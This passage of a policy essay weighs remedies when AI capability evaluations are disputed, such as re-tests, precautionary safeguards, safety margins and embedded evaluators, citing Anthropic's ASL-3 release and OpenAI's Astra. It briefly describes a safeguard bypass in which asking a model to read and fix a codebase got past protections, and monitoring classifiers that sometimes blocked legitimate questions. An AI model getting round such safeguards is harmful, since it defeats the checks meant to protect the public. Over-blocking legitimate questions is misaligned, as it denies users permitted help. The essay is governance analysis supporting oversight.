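Running the models can be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so its 12 runs probably cost about $2,000. GPT-6 Astra's median was $429, or about $4,700 for 11 runs. Skilled people are harder to find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical talent, but note that it pays less than the private sector. Spending two months rechecking one finding would also keep specialists from using that time to evaluate a model that no outsider has examined.

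Evaluators therefore have to choose which findings to re-test. A re-test is most worthwhile when the original score was near the cut-off, the elicitation looks weak and the possible harm is severe. Evaluators can also reuse existing tests. Success rates on the Zero Energy range no longer separate the two Astra models, but evaluators could still use the range to challenge another developer's statement that its model is much less capable than either. AISI expects to test other companies' models.

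Large developers could also pay into a common fund for re-tests. That would bring in money without making an evaluator dependent on the company it is testing, though it wouldn't quickly increase the number of specialists.

### Rivals could use challenges to cause delay

If every challenge froze a release, competitors would have an obvious reason to file them. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows how disruptive a contested claim can be, though nothing suggests that a rival caused it. As Anthropic understood it, the trigger was a way around its safeguards that essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company objected that the flaws looked simple and that other public models could find them too, but it still lost both products for about three weeks.

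Screening all challenges would be better than banning those from competitors, who may know more about the subject than anyone else outside the developer. The challenger could disclose its interests and give a specific reason for doubt, such as a run that others can reproduce. A second challenge to the same model would need new evidence.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, according to Riegler and colleagues, gives a jailbreak a zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time without extra expert help. A screener could likewise reject a challenge that only shows a new model doing what older public models already do, unless the challenger argues that those models are over the threshold too.

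### Treating the model as over the threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. The relevant threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy required the safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

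Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the decision. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the weapons-related proxy tasks, and some outside red-teamers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and noted that determining a model's status takes longer the closer it is to a threshold. Precaution is therefore most useful when a re-test is likely to take longest.

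The safeguards included more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights and separate AI models that monitored conversations for help with biological weapons. This monitoring used a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic limited the burden by blocking only a narrow range of material and exempting some vetted users. It had started preparing after it released Sonnet 3.7, so the safeguards were ready in time. A developer that started later might have to delay its release.

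Precaution doesn't end every dispute. Anthropic still had to conclude that Opus 4 didn't need the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, and critics could have challenged that conclusion too. Anthropic also kept testing whether the model needed ASL-3 and reserved the right to remove those safeguards if it didn't.

OpenAI acted on its suspicions about Astra in August 2026, and they turned out to be right. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some requests still got past the model's own refusals, so even a correct precaution leaves some risk.

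### Other remedies and their costs

With a safety margin, any model that scores inside it automatically gets the stronger safeguards, and nobody has to prove that the developer's elicitation was poor. But a margin needs a numerical cut-off, which a finding based on expert opinion may not have. Barnett and Thiergart also criticize the related idea of a buffer between early warning signs and dangerous abilities, because the two could appear at the same time.

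Publishing fuller evidence takes little effort and may settle a dispute about reasoning or scoring, but it can't reveal an ability that no test brought out.

Embedded evaluators can question a weak test before there is a public finding to dispute. This matters more now that risks emerge earlier, during development, as AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes. But they need access and salaries even when every finding is correct, and they may become reluctant to criticize people they work with every day.

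Each remedy has to balance the risk of placing unnecessary safeguards on a safe model against the risk of leaving a dangerous one without the safeguards it needs.

| Remedy | Cost if the original finding was right | Cost if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Re-test | Specialists' time and some risk of an accident | Danger until the result arrives, and afterwards if the re-test misses the ability |
| Treat the model as over the threshold | Blocked legitimate requests, plus computing and security costs | Harm that gets past the stronger safeguards |
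| Safety margin | The same safeguard costs for every safe model inside the margin | Continued danger if the score fell below the margin |
| Fuller evidence | Staff time and perhaps some trade secrets | Danger until someone spots the mistake, which may never happen if the test was weak |
| Continuous evaluators | Permanent staff and access | Little if they catch the mistake early, but false reassurance if they miss it |

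Safeguards are worth having if the harm they would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the model is dangerous, exceeds their cost. If that chance is 20%, the harm must be more than 5 times the cost. If a good re-test then finds nothing and the chance falls to 7%, the harm must be more than about 14 times the cost.

Safeguards against a weapon that could kill millions would easily pass either test, so one failed re-test might not justify removing them, though it could justify removing safeguards against a smaller harm. This is a reason to combine the two remedies by applying the safeguards at once and using the re-test to help decide whether to keep them.

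### What has to be decided first

A re-test changes nothing unless someone has to act on the result. If no regulator can impose terms, the developer and the challenger need to agree on them, and on how to handle conflicting scores, before the runs begin.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) would place the burden of proof on developers. Each company would have to list and justify the assumptions behind its evaluations, for example that a model which fails the proxy task would also fail the real one. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if the experts found them inadequate. But Barnett and Thiergart also believe that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so applying their rule strictly would halt a lot of work on models that may not be dangerous.

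A milder rule seems more practical. The challenger would first have to give a specific, credible reason to doubt the finding. The developer would then have to justify it, or apply stronger safeguards if it couldn't.

A developer benefits from delay if its model stays available without new restrictions during the re-test, but taking the model offline helps the developer's competitors. Keeping it available with stronger safeguards is a reasonable compromise, provided that the safeguards also cover use inside the company, as OpenAI's did with Astra. The developer of an open-weight model can't take back a release, so it should wait for the result before publishing the weights.

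A deadline of twenty business days may be enough if the evaluator already has suitable tests, but not if it has to build something like Zero Energy first. The temporary safeguards should outlast any delay that the developer causes. They should lapse if the evaluator never starts, because otherwise a challenge could burden a model indefinitely.

**A finding overturned after release.** The developer of a hosted model can strengthen its safeguards, limit it to vetted customers or withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June. It should also search its records for misuse that the earlier safeguards missed, and recheck any newer model that it cleared by comparison with this one. These steps won't stop someone who already has the weights. In that case, the developer and the government should warn the people who would have to deal with an attack, such as software maintainers or public health agencies.

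Fining a developer for every overturned finding would give it a reason to test and publish less. If the developer tested in good faith, paying for the safeguards and the extra checks is probably enough. Fines make more sense for a developer that hid results or obstructed the re-test.
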